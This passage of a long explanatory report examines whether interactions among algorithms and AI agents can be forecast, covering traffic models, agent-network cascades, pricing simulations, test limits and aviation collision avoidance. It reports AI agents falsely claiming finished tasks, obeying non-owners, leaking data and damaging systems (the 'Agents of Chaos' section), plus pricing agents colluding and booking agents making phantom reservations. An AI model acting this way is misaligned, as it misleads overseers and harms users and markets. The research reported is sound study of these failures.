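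new odds = (old odds)^(1 − σ) × e^(−a(x − b))

Here b is the share at which the two roads are equally slow, σ is the rate of memory loss, and a is the strength of the whole population's response. Because a grows in proportion to the amount of traffic, more traffic can make stable roads unstable, even if no driver's habits change.

Without memory loss, traffic settles at b only if a is no more than 2/(b(1 − b)), which is about 8.3 when b is 0.4. As a rises above this limit, traffic first alternates between two values, then between more, and eventually becomes chaotic. Memory loss can prevent the chaos. Bielawski and colleagues proved that, for a strong enough response, almost all starting points lead to a simple two-day alternation if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). This range includes 0.4 when σ is 0.5 (0.33 to 0.67) but not when σ is 0.25 (0.43 to 0.57). If one road is much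 faster than the other, so that b is 0.2, σ must exceed 0.75 for b to fall within the range.

Predictable traffic can still be terrible. With b at 0.4, σ at 0.5 and a at 35, the formula puts about 99% of drivers on the first road one day and almost none the next.

### Agents that try to predict one another

Sometimes an outcome is hard to calculate in advance because the agents are also predicting each other. In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If B has been alternating and A expects tails next, A will play tails. But if B is equally good at predicting A, she will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong.

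The usual solution is for both players to choose at random, with equal probability when the prizes are equal. Each can then correctly predict the probability of the other's next move, but not the move itself. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that this solution fails when neither player knows how much the other values each prize. In their example, the prizes are an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips.

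A perfectly rational player will mix heads and tails only if both have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, for example, B will mix only if her values for the four prizes satisfy one exact equation. But those values were fixed before the game began, and she could have reached only finitely many predictions by any given day. The probability that her values fit one of those predictions exactly is zero. So she will choose heads or tails for certain, and so will A. No pair of certain choices is best for both players, so at least one of them will be predicting badly.

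This simple argument works for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young proved a version for players who also plan ahead, in two-player games of pure conflict where every equilibrium requires the players to choose randomly among all their moves. Each player's payoffs contain a small random element that only that player knows, and the players learn only from each other's actions. At least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't go to zero. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* concludes that substantial errors occur "a positive fraction of the time", so the players may still predict well on many occasions.

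The theorem assumes that payoffs are private, so it doesn't apply to an outside observer who has both players' code and can see what each is trying to achieve. Foster and Young note that an observer may find regular averages where the players can't predict each other. For example, under a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will keep using moves with the same frequencies as before. When both players follow this rule in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of play approach the equilibrium, even though the players' individual forecasts keep failing.

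The proof also requires perfectly rational players, who stop randomizing entirely if one move is better by even a billionth of a cent. An algorithm that randomizes between moves of nearly equal value doesn't meet this requirement. Competing companies fit the theorem's conditions better than an outside observer with full access does, because they usually hide their costs and aims from one another.

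### Forecasts that change the outcome

An outside observer can face a similar difficulty, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that encourages supporters of the trailing candidate to vote. Researchers call such predictions performative.

Trivedi and colleagues argue more broadly that when an AI system exploits a pattern in past data, other people and algorithms have a reason to change their behaviour, and the pattern disappears. The more aggressively the system exploits the pattern, the faster the others adapt. In their hypothetical example, three AI reservation services in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because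 demand appears to be high. Restaurants that are supposedly full end the evening with empty tables.

This is a scenario, not an experiment, and the paper doesn't estimate how fast such patterns disappear in general. But the scenario explains why a model fitted to past behaviour can fail as soon as somebody starts using it. Trivedi and colleagues also call the adaptations "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". In the restaurant example, one could expect overbooking without knowing which restaurant would do it first.

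A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a traffic service announces that a share f of drivers will take the first road, and as a result the actual share is 0.9 − 0.8f. If the service announces 70%, only 34% will take that road, but if it announces 50%, exactly 50% will. If the actual share changes smoothly with the announced one, at least one announcement will come true. The forecaster needs to know how people will react to find such an announcement.

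If reactions are abrupt, there may be no such announcement. If everyone takes the first road when the service announces less than 50%, and the other road when it announces 50% or more, every possible announcement will be wrong. This resembles matching pennies, where a tiny difference in expected value makes a player switch completely from one move to the other. The service could keep its forecast private, but then drivers couldn't use it. A regulator may also forecast a crash so that it can suspend trading and prevent it, in which case the forecast is meant to turn out wrong.

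### Predicting averages instead of paths

An air molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, according to *Prediction* (2010), but forecasting the temperature of an office does not require following its roughly 10^25 molecules. Describing a system by a few large-scale quantities instead of all its details is called coarse-graining.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change state according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some can imitate any computer, and in general the only known way to find out what they will do is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a new rule that worked on the blocks directly. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability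 of complex systems* (2008) explains that simplifying the starting pattern and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original system and then simplifying. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules even for some of the most complex automata, including rule 110, which became much simpler and predictable.

The two roads are another example. If drivers don't forget, the logarithm of the odds changes by −a(x − b) each day, so over n days it changes by −a times the sum of the differences between x and b. Metaxas and Sapsis note that the long-run average of x is always b, even when the daily traffic is chaotic. This is because the logarithm of the odds stays within fixed limits, so the sum of the differences does too, and dividing that sum by a growing number of days brings the average difference to zero.

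If a is 20, b is 0.4 and 20% of drivers take the first road on the first day, the formula gives these shares for that road over eight days: 20%, 93%, 0.03%, 49%, 13%, 97%, 0.04% and 52%. Their average is 40.6%, already close to 40%. But a planner who knew only the average would build the road for 40% of the traffic, and on some days nearly all of the traffic would use it.

Averages are also unreliable when algorithms act alike. Suppose 10,000 trading programs each decide independently, with equal probability, whether to buy or sell. The number of buyers will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. If all the programs use the same model and receive the same data, all of them may buy, or none. The average is 5,000 whether the programs decide independently or share a model. An observer would need to know how many of them share a model to forecast the danger, and financial supervisors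 often don't know this.

For some systems, even the averages cannot be calculated. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) presents a simple system whose typical long-run statistics are not computable, meaning that no program can work them out to any desired accuracy. Like the imitation of computers, this requires that nothing disturb the system. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) shows that any amount of noise makes such statistics computable, though the calculation may still take too long to be useful.

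### What an observer can still forecast

Whether a forecast is possible depends on what the observer wants to know.

| Forecast | What makes it possible | What can make it fail or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The exact path | Known programs and inputs, and a computer fast enough to run ahead | Unknown inputs, especially in a chaotic system |
| The long-run average | Many independent algorithms, or a rule with a provable average | Algorithms that act alike, or harm that comes from peaks |
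| The range of outcomes | A limit that no step can cross | A range too wide to be useful |
| The probability of a named failure | Good estimates of how often its causes occur | Causes that occur together, or a failure nobody thought of |

Biggar and colleagues describe a theorem about ranges of outcomes, proved by the mathematician Charles Conley. Every system of the kind they study, even a chaotic one, eventually settles into a set of states. Within that set, the system can get from any state to any other if it receives arbitrarily small nudges along the way. The theorem guarantees that such sets exist, but finding them for a particular system may be difficult.

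A designer can often set a range directly. If bordeebook's software had refused to charge more than $100, and both prices had started below that, profnath's price could never have exceeded $99.83. This follows from the two rules without calculating each price change. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs, because it concerns arbitrary programs, and designers can choose programs whose limits are easy to prove. Engineers use formal verification to prove limits on much larger systems.

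To decide whether to prevent a rare failure, it can be enough to know how often its causes coincide. Suppose two programs, like the Enactors at AWS, update a directory once a second. One update in 10,000 suffers a long delay, and one delayed update in 100 overlaps with a clean-up that deletes its plan. The probability of failure is then one in a million per update. At 86,400 updates a day, the operator should expect a failure about every 12 days, and the probability of at least one within 30 days is about 93%. The operator can't predict the day of a failure from these figures, but they are reason enough to fix the programs. If the same overload causes both the delays and the clean-ups, they will coincide more often, and the first failure will probably come sooner.

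## How well do tests and simulations forecast interactions?

Anyone who knows two pricing rules can calculate how they will interact. An AI agent built on a language model has no such short rule, so forecasting its interactions has to start with tests. Developers can test one agent and infer how a group will behave, or simulate a group and infer how a deployed group will behave. Either inference can fail, and there is much better evidence about the first than about the second.

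### Moral opinions, alone and in a group

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, asked six language models how far they agreed with 90 moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight, and others about accepting some harm for a greater good. Each model rated every statement 12 times alone. The researchers then put six agents in a shared chat, let them take turns for four rounds, and used the average of their last answers as the group's answer. Some groups consisted of six copies of one model, and others had one agent from each model. The isolated models also received a prompt describing them as part of a group, so that a difference in wording couldn't explain a difference in answers.

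For most models, the answers agents gave alone did not reliably predict the answers of a group of copies. As agents in a group responded to one another, they tended to move towards the ends of the scale. The average of the six models' isolated answers also predicted the mixed groups' answers poorly. A separate language model, used to classify the agents' stated reasons, often labelled the reason for a changed answer as peer pressure.

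Some groups had a supervisor, an extra agent that spoke to each of the others separately and tried to bring them to agreement. The agents' reasoning often didn't end up between their own usual reasoning and the supervisor's, though one might expect it to.

These results are weaker evidence of unpredictability than they may appear. Erisken and colleagues chose a prompt that led most groups to agree within four rounds, so part of the convergence came from the design. The answers models gave in isolation also depended on how the questions were posed. Reversing both the statements and the answer scale should have left the scores unchanged, but it shifted most models' scores on harm considerably.

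The forecast was also very simple, because it assumed that agents answer in a group as they do alone. It would fail if groups of one model always answered half a point more extremely than isolated copies of that model, but a forecaster who knew about the shift could correct for it. A better forecast would include how an agent reacts to other agents, which nobody can learn by testing it alone.

### From one agent to a network of a thousand

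Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this reaction directly. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small language model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post, such as "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", after being told how many of its contacts had shared it.

A few randomly chosen agents share the post at the start. In each round, an agent decides whether to share the post if more of its contacts have shared it since the agent last decided. An agent that declines may get another chance later, but sharing can't be undone. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

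The forecast of a cascade takes four steps:

1. Measure f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini described each situation to a single agent 200 times and counted how often it answered yes. The standard error of such an estimate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 0.035.
2. Allow for repeated chances. An agent with m sharing contacts has usually made a decision at each lower number too. The probability that it has shared by then is F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k)). If f is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one, two and three sharing contacts, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.75.
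3. Use F to calculate q, the probability that a given contact of an agent ends up sharing.
4. Use q and F to calculate what share of all agents the post will reach.

The third step uses mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with statistically typical ones. Suppose that every agent in a large random network has exactly four contacts, and that it shares the post as soon as two of them have. Let ρ be the share of agents that start the cascade. A contact will have shared if it was one of those agents or if at least two of its other three contacts have shared, so

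q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³).

The unknown q appears on both sides because each agent's decision depends on its neighbours' decisions. To solve the equation, one can start with q = 0, calculate the right-hand side, put the result back in as the new q, and repeat. If ρ is 10%, q rises to 10%, 12.5% and 13.9%, and eventually settles at 16.7%. The final step then gives the following results:

| Agents sharing at the start | Agents sharing at the end |
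|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 11% | 30% |
| 12% | 100% |

The tipping point lies between 11% and 12%, at exactly one-ninth. Below it, the calculation settles at a low value of q, but above it there is no low value to settle at, so the post spreads to everyone.

Baumann and Starnini did the same calculation with the measured probabilities and with networks in which the number of contacts varied. They then ran the full simulations, querying the language model for every decision, with 100 cascades at almost every starting share they tried. The forecasts closely matched the results, including the approximate tipping points. The tipping point depended heavily on the post. In random networks with an average of five contacts, one post had to start with about 6% of agents to reach half the network, while another had to start with about 21%.

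### Two contacts out of ten, or twenty out of a hundred

The forecasts were accurate only when they accounted for k, the agent's total number of contacts. When an agent learned that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, it shared the post at most 1% of the time. When it learned that 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, which is one-fifth in both cases, would give both agents the same probability of sharing it.

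A rule based only on the number of sharing contacts fails as well. Baumann and Starnini report the fraction at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share. Multiplying it by k gives the number:

| Total contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12 to 18 |

To see how much this matters, they replaced the detailed measurements with an average over all values of k and repeated the forecasts. In networks with a few hubs (agents with very many contacts), the averaged forecast predicted that posts would spread widely from almost any start. In the full simulations, between about 6% and 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. The average counted each value of k once, however many agents had it, so values of ten or more made up 94% of the average even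 though only 11% of agents in these networks had that many contacts.

Weighting each value of k by the number of agents that had it is a more sensible way to average, but the forecasts of a post's final reach were still off by an average of at least 2.9 percentage points for every post and network.

The average does not always err in the same direction, so no fixed correction could repair a forecast that ignores k. In a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, the post about guns spread from about 3% of agents to half of them. The averaged forecast missed this. It predicted that an agent would have a 45% chance of sharing the post if one of its three contacts had shared it, but the measured figure was 82%.

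Small errors also matter more near a tipping point. If each additional sharing contact leads to 0.5 further ones on average, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it leads to 0.95 further ones, the total is 20. Forecasters are therefore most likely to be wrong about whether a post will spread at all when the network is close to tipping.

Baumann and Starnini point out that the match between forecast and simulation is expected. Their agents had no memory and knew only the post, m and k, and in the simulation they answered the same question that the researchers had already asked 200 times. Two of the posts still spread slightly earlier than forecast, which is odd given this setup. The study is better evidence of what a measurement must include than of how predictable realistic agents are. It covers one small model, one prompt, four posts and a yes-or-no choice. A deployed agent may remember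 earlier exchanges, read its contacts' arguments and trust some contacts more than others.

The method also requires many queries. An agent with k contacts can be in k different situations, so the number of queries grows with the square of the largest k. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. Since people rarely know the full structure of a real social network, they may not know which values of k to measure.

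The findings of Erisken and colleagues and of Baumann and Starnini are therefore consistent. Tests of a single agent can forecast a group's behavior if the agent receives the same information in the test as it would in the group, but they can mislead if it doesn't.

### A bias that no single agent had

Memory makes this condition much harder to meet. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five turns but had no information that it belonged to a larger group.

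With three of the four language models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. The fourth, the older Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. An existing mathematical model of the naming game reproduced this process well, so researchers could predict that a convention would form.

The mathematical model gives every letter the same chance of becoming the convention, but the agents' groups strongly favoured some letters. Sometimes the preferences of single agents explained this. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents usually picked A and so did the group. But when the list had ten letters and left out A, single agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant bias in the first turn, and their groups still favoured particular letters.

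To trace the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, which were M and Q in the example they analysed most closely. Whichever letter an agent had used, it almost always repeated it after a success and switched after a failure. The choices remained balanced through the second turn. In the third, agents with one particular history of two failures picked M 84.8% of the time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped picked Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore succeeded slightly more often, more agents remembered succeeding with it, and its advantage grew.

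Testing every possible memory would have found this bias, but testing only the first or second turn would have missed it. Each remembered turn contains the agent's own letter and its partner's, so two letters give 4 combinations per turn and 4⁵, or 1,024, possible memories of five turns. Ten letters give 100⁵, or ten billion, and testing each memory with 200 queries would take two trillion queries. Many of these memories would rarely occur, so a forecaster could save effort by simulating some groups first and measuring only the memories that are common in them.

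The bias also affected how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other letter, and once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. More were needed when the existing convention was the letter that groups tended to favour. In earlier theoretical models, the share needed ranged from 10% to 40% of the group, and in an experiment with people it was about 25%. If that share differs between the two letters, a forecast that uses one figure for both will be wrong about at least one.

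### Which team of agents will work best?

Companies that build teams of agents often need to know only which arrangement of agents suits a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked independently and the system combined their results. The others had a central coordinator, direct messages between agents, or both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of arrangement, language model and task, with the same tools and computing budget for each. The tasks included web browsing, financial analysis and planning in a game.

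Compared with a single agent, teams performed up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which agents could divide among themselves, and up to 70.0% worse on planning, where each step depended on the one before. Errors spread most in teams whose members worked independently, because the system combined their results without checking them first. Kim and colleagues estimate that these teams multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

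They then fitted a statistical model to predict performance and tested it on held-out data. It explained about 37% of the variation in performance (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). The rules they derived from it identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations. The 87% figure can be much higher than the 37% because choosing the best arrangement requires only the right ranking. Suppose a coordinated team would solve 60% of a set of tasks and a single agent 50%. A forecast of 45% for the team and 40% for the single agent is much too low for both but still ranks them correctly.

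Random guessing among five arrangements would be right 20% of the time, so 87% is a considerable improvement. It would be less impressive if one arrangement usually won, because always choosing that one might also score well. The statistical model's inputs also include measurements of how the agents coordinated, such as how many messages they sent and how often they repeated one another's work. Someone has to run the team to obtain these, so the full model does not forecast the behaviour of a team that has never worked together. Kim and colleagues claim that it generalises only "in a restricted sense".

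All the agents in these teams also worked on the same task for the same owner. The results are useful to a company designing its own system, but they don't show how that system will behave when it interacts with a competitor's agents.

### Simulated sellers and real petrol stations

Pricing is one of the few areas where simulations of competing algorithms can be compared with a real market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. The programs could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the economists forced one program to cut its price,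 the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The threat of such a price war made undercutting unprofitable.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the learning programs with language models and again found prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the instructions' wording affected how high the prices went.

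The simulations point in the same direction as the study of German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only after both stations had apparently adopted pricing software. The timing matches less well. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 137 years to complete 500,000. In Germany, margins rose after about a year. The commercial software may have learned faster, perhaps from past data or from many stations at once, or it may have raised margins in some other way.

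The simulations were therefore a good warning that high prices could emerge without an agreement. But a competition authority could not have used them to predict when this would happen in a particular town or how much drivers would pay.

### Two weeks with live agents

Researchers can make a test more realistic by giving agents real tools and letting people interact with them freely. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in this way for two weeks in a laboratory. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to the messaging service Discord, and they could store files and run commands on a computer. The researchers made some ordinary requests and some that were meant to cause trouble.

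The paper describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, damaged systems and used resources without limit. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. Most of these failures can happen with only one agent and one person. Unsafe practices also spread from agent to agent, which testing a single agent in isolation could not have revealed.

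A collection of cases can prove that a failure is possible, which is all *Agents of Chaos* claims to do, but it can't show how common the failure is. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and selected the most informative incidents, so a problem that occurs in one of eleven cases wouldn't necessarily occur in 9% of deployments. To estimate a rate, someone would have to count all the occasions when the failure could have happened, under conditions similar to ordinary use.

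### What tests leave out

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two guides to these problems for the Australian government. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that all belong to one organisation. Reid and colleagues call simulation the main tool for testing such systems before deployment, but warn that its results may not carry over to the real world. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents with different owners.

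A company can simulate all its own agents, but it doesn't have its competitors' or customers' agents. It can build plausible substitutes or use copies of its own agent, and the results then depend on how closely these resemble the real ones. Reid and colleagues recommend that the rules of a shared marketplace require joint tests, but this doesn't help on the open internet, where an agent may meet others whose owners haven't agreed to any rules. An unfamiliar agent may also behave well in a test and differently afterwards. No number of harmless test results can rule out harmful behaviour, though a single test can reveal it.

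A short test can miss behaviour that develops later, because agents react to what has already happened. The letter bias in Ashery and colleagues' study first appeared in the third turn, and the agents in *MAEBE* had only four rounds to talk. Longer simulations help, but they require more computation and give errors in the simulated environment more time to accumulate.

Simulations can miss rare failures. If a developer runs a simulation 1,000 times and sees no failure, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3% per run. A system with a 0.3% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without failing (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A deployed system with 100,000 similar interactions a day could therefore still fail about 300 times a day.

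To allow for differences between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If 0.1% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the developer should plan for 0.5%. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. If no simulated run fails, the method gives an estimate of zero, however large the factor. Using the upper limit of 0.3% from the previous example would avoid this.

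To find very rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer stress tests to repeated runs under normal conditions. A tester can cut off an agent's tools, give two agents contradictory goals or add an agent that malfunctions. Such tests find more failures per run, but their results, like the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, don't show how often those failures will occur in normal use.

**Changes after testing.** Behaviour in a group can be so sensitive to instructions that Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as effectively a different agent. A developer who updates the language model has even more reason to repeat the tests. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that broad patterns survive an update, as the arrangements that worked better with older models tended to work better with newer ones too. Precise figures are less likely to survive. Baumann and Starnini,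 for example, expect that tipping points like theirs will need to be measured separately for each model.

Changes made by other people can also make a test out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents may be using new strategies to compete for the same places. The test no longer represents the conditions the company's agent works in, even though that agent hasn't changed. They recommend updating the simulated marketplace regularly, and suggest comparing the agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which at least shows whether the agent itself has drifted.

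Testers can also be wrong about which agents will interact. OpenAI intended each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone, but they formed a group. A simulation would have missed this unless the testers had thought to connect agents they believed were separate.

### Has anyone scored a forecast against a real deployment?

The most convincing test of a forecasting method would be to publish a forecast about a group of agents before deployment and then compare it with what happened. None of these studies did so. Baumann and Starnini compared their forecasts with simulated networks, and Kim and colleagues used held-out benchmark results. The pricing simulations can be compared with the petrol study, but only after the fact, and the two involve different algorithms. Baumann and Starnini suggest that researchers could one day use measured responses to predict a population's behaviour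 before deployment, but only after testing such predictions on real social networks.

Developers could collect this evidence as part of their normal work. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simplified simulations to a realistic but isolated environment, then a limited pilot with real users, and then full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, a developer could write down the failure rate, or the range of prices or messages, that they expect at the next stage, and then check whether the prediction was right. Reid and colleagues advise investigating any discrepancy before moving on. A pilot can still give a false impression of safety, because it usually has more human supervision than the full deployment, and people may quietly correct mistakes that the agents would otherwise pass to one another.

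## When have engineers managed to predict or prevent interactions?

Engineers have sometimes found harmful interactions before anyone encountered them, or made them very rare. The best-documented cases come from telephone networks, aviation and financial markets. Each success depended on conditions that other settings where algorithms interact may lack.

### Two features on one telephone line

A feature, such as call forwarding, is an addition to a basic telephone service. Telephone companies became able to offer features in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches, as Zave (1999) explains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. Developers usually built and tested each feature separately.

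Suppose Ann's phone line has two features. Call waiting makes her phone beep when a second call arrives during a conversation, and call forwarding when busy sends the second call to a colleague. Each works well alone, but the network can't both hold a call for Ann and send it away, so one feature must fail when she has both. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) gives this as a simple example. Other conflicts involve several people. Ben blocks calls from his phone to Carl, then calls Dora, who forwards her calls to Carl when she is busy. The network must either connect Ben to the number he blocked or fail to forward Dora's call. Testing Ben's or Dora's line alone would not reveal this conflict.

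A phone company with 30 features has 435 pairs of features to check on a single line, and another 900 pairs that combine a caller's feature with a receiver's. Starting in the 1990s, researchers developed offline methods, which look for conflicts during design, and online methods, which look for them during calls.

In one offline method, engineers write a logical statement of what each of two features should achieve, and check that it holds when that feature is added to the basic service. Then they add both features and check whether both statements still hold. A program called a model checker can do this by exploring every state the system can reach. However, five phones with ten states each have 100,000 combined states, and most of the studies that Calder and colleagues reviewed examined only some of the possible behaviour. Many engineers therefore began with a quick filter to discard unlikely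 conflicts, then had experts examine the rest.

Online methods often use a feature manager, a program that watches the messages in the network. In a design by Marples and Magill, the manager treats any attempt by two features to handle the same event as a conflict. It undoes their actions, works out the alternatives and chooses one by a fixed order of priority. It needs no advance information about the features, so it can also deal with new ones. A manager can also end the call, which annoys the callers but does little harm.

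After a decade of this research, Calder and colleagues judged the results mixed. Competitors in two public contests had found unexpected interactions, and engineers had used a model checker on parts of a commercial Lucent telephone server. But most experiments were small and covered conflicts researchers already knew about. Only two online systems appeared to have reached industry. Calder and colleagues suspected that companies had dealt with most conflicts pragmatically at design time, though they rarely disclosed their methods.

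Checking at design time is easiest when one company runs the network and can inspect every feature. Calder and colleagues expected deregulation to end this arrangement, because competing providers would keep their features' workings secret and new features would appear too often for anyone to know of them all. Chiodo and Müller made a very similar point about algorithms 23 years later. In *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (2003), Calder, Kolberg and colleagues proposed an online technique for companies that cannot or will not share information.

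### Proving safety from contracts

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers avoid checking every combination. They give each component a contract, made up of an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. They prove that each component meets its contract, and then that the guarantees together make all the assumptions true.

For example, suppose programs A and B share a server that can answer 100 requests a second and rejects the rest. A's contract is to send at most 60 requests a second, as long as the server has never rejected one. B's contract is the same, but with a limit of 40. After a rejection, each program resends the rejected request in the next second, along with its new ones.

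The proof avoids circularity by working forward one second at a time. How many requests the programs send depends on the server's performance, which in turn depends on the programs. Nothing has gone wrong before the first second, so A and B together send at most 100 requests in that second and the server answers them all. The assumption therefore holds in the next second, and in every later one. The proof uses only the contracts, so A's owner can rewrite the whole program without affecting B, provided the new version keeps A's contract.

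Now program C arrives without a contract. It sends 10 new requests a second and also repeats any that the server rejects. If A and B are sending as much as they may, the load grows as follows:

| Second | New requests | Repeated requests | Total | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 110 | 20 | 130 | 30 |
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 200 | 100 |

By the tenth second, the server is rejecting half of all requests, although A and B have kept their contracts. The proof was correct, but it assumed that nobody else would use the server. The owner could make that assumption hold again by having the server ignore programs without a contract. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the server only has to check who sent each request and count how many have arrived.

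Engineers have used similar reasoning on real designs. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions that the company Rockwell Collins applied compositional verification to models of an aircraft's control system. This method builds a proof about a system from proofs about its parts.

### How two aircraft decide which one climbs

In Chiodo and Müller's imagined crash, two self-driving cars swerve into each other because neither knows what the other will do. Airliners solve the same problem with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the United States has required it since the end of 1993 on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats.

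TCAS runs through its calculations once a second and can track up to 30 aircraft, as slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explain. A guide on the aviation safety website SKYbrary describes how it chooses its advice:

1. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the two are approaching. At 9 nautical miles and 900 knots, they are 36 seconds apart.
2. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it warns the pilots when about 48 seconds remain and gives an instruction at about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be.
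3. To choose the instruction, it calculates how much vertical distance a climb and a descent would each produce. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so.

The two TCAS units exchange their choices over a data link. Once one has chosen to climb, the other must choose to descend. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice, a rule the imagined cars lacked.

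TCAS can't give instructions about an aircraft that doesn't report its altitude, and it gives none within about 1,000 feet of the ground. Its designers also assumed that a pilot would begin to respond to a first instruction within five seconds.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger plane were both flying at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, one air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone while his colleague rested. He noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's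 crew kept following the controller. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing received its instruction. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

The two TCAS units had correctly chosen opposite directions. But the controller was not part of their exchange, and the Tupolev's crew did not tell him about the instruction to climb. The BFU also found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground.

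The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the Tupolev would have passed safely above if it had stayed level. TCAS could therefore have prevented the collision if the Tupolev's crew had only ignored its instruction, but not when they did the opposite.

Version 7.1 of TCAS addresses this by immediately reversing the instructions to both aircraft if one descends after being told to climb, as Rosenkrans (2009) explains in *Separation Anxiety*. With this version, the Boeing could have climbed. Some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" had also climbed or descended faster when they should have done so more slowly, so version 7.1 tells them to level off. Regulators were still proposing rules on the new version in 2009, nearly seven years after the collision. Changes to a common standard are slow, but once they are compulsory, every aircraft follows the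 same rules.

### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

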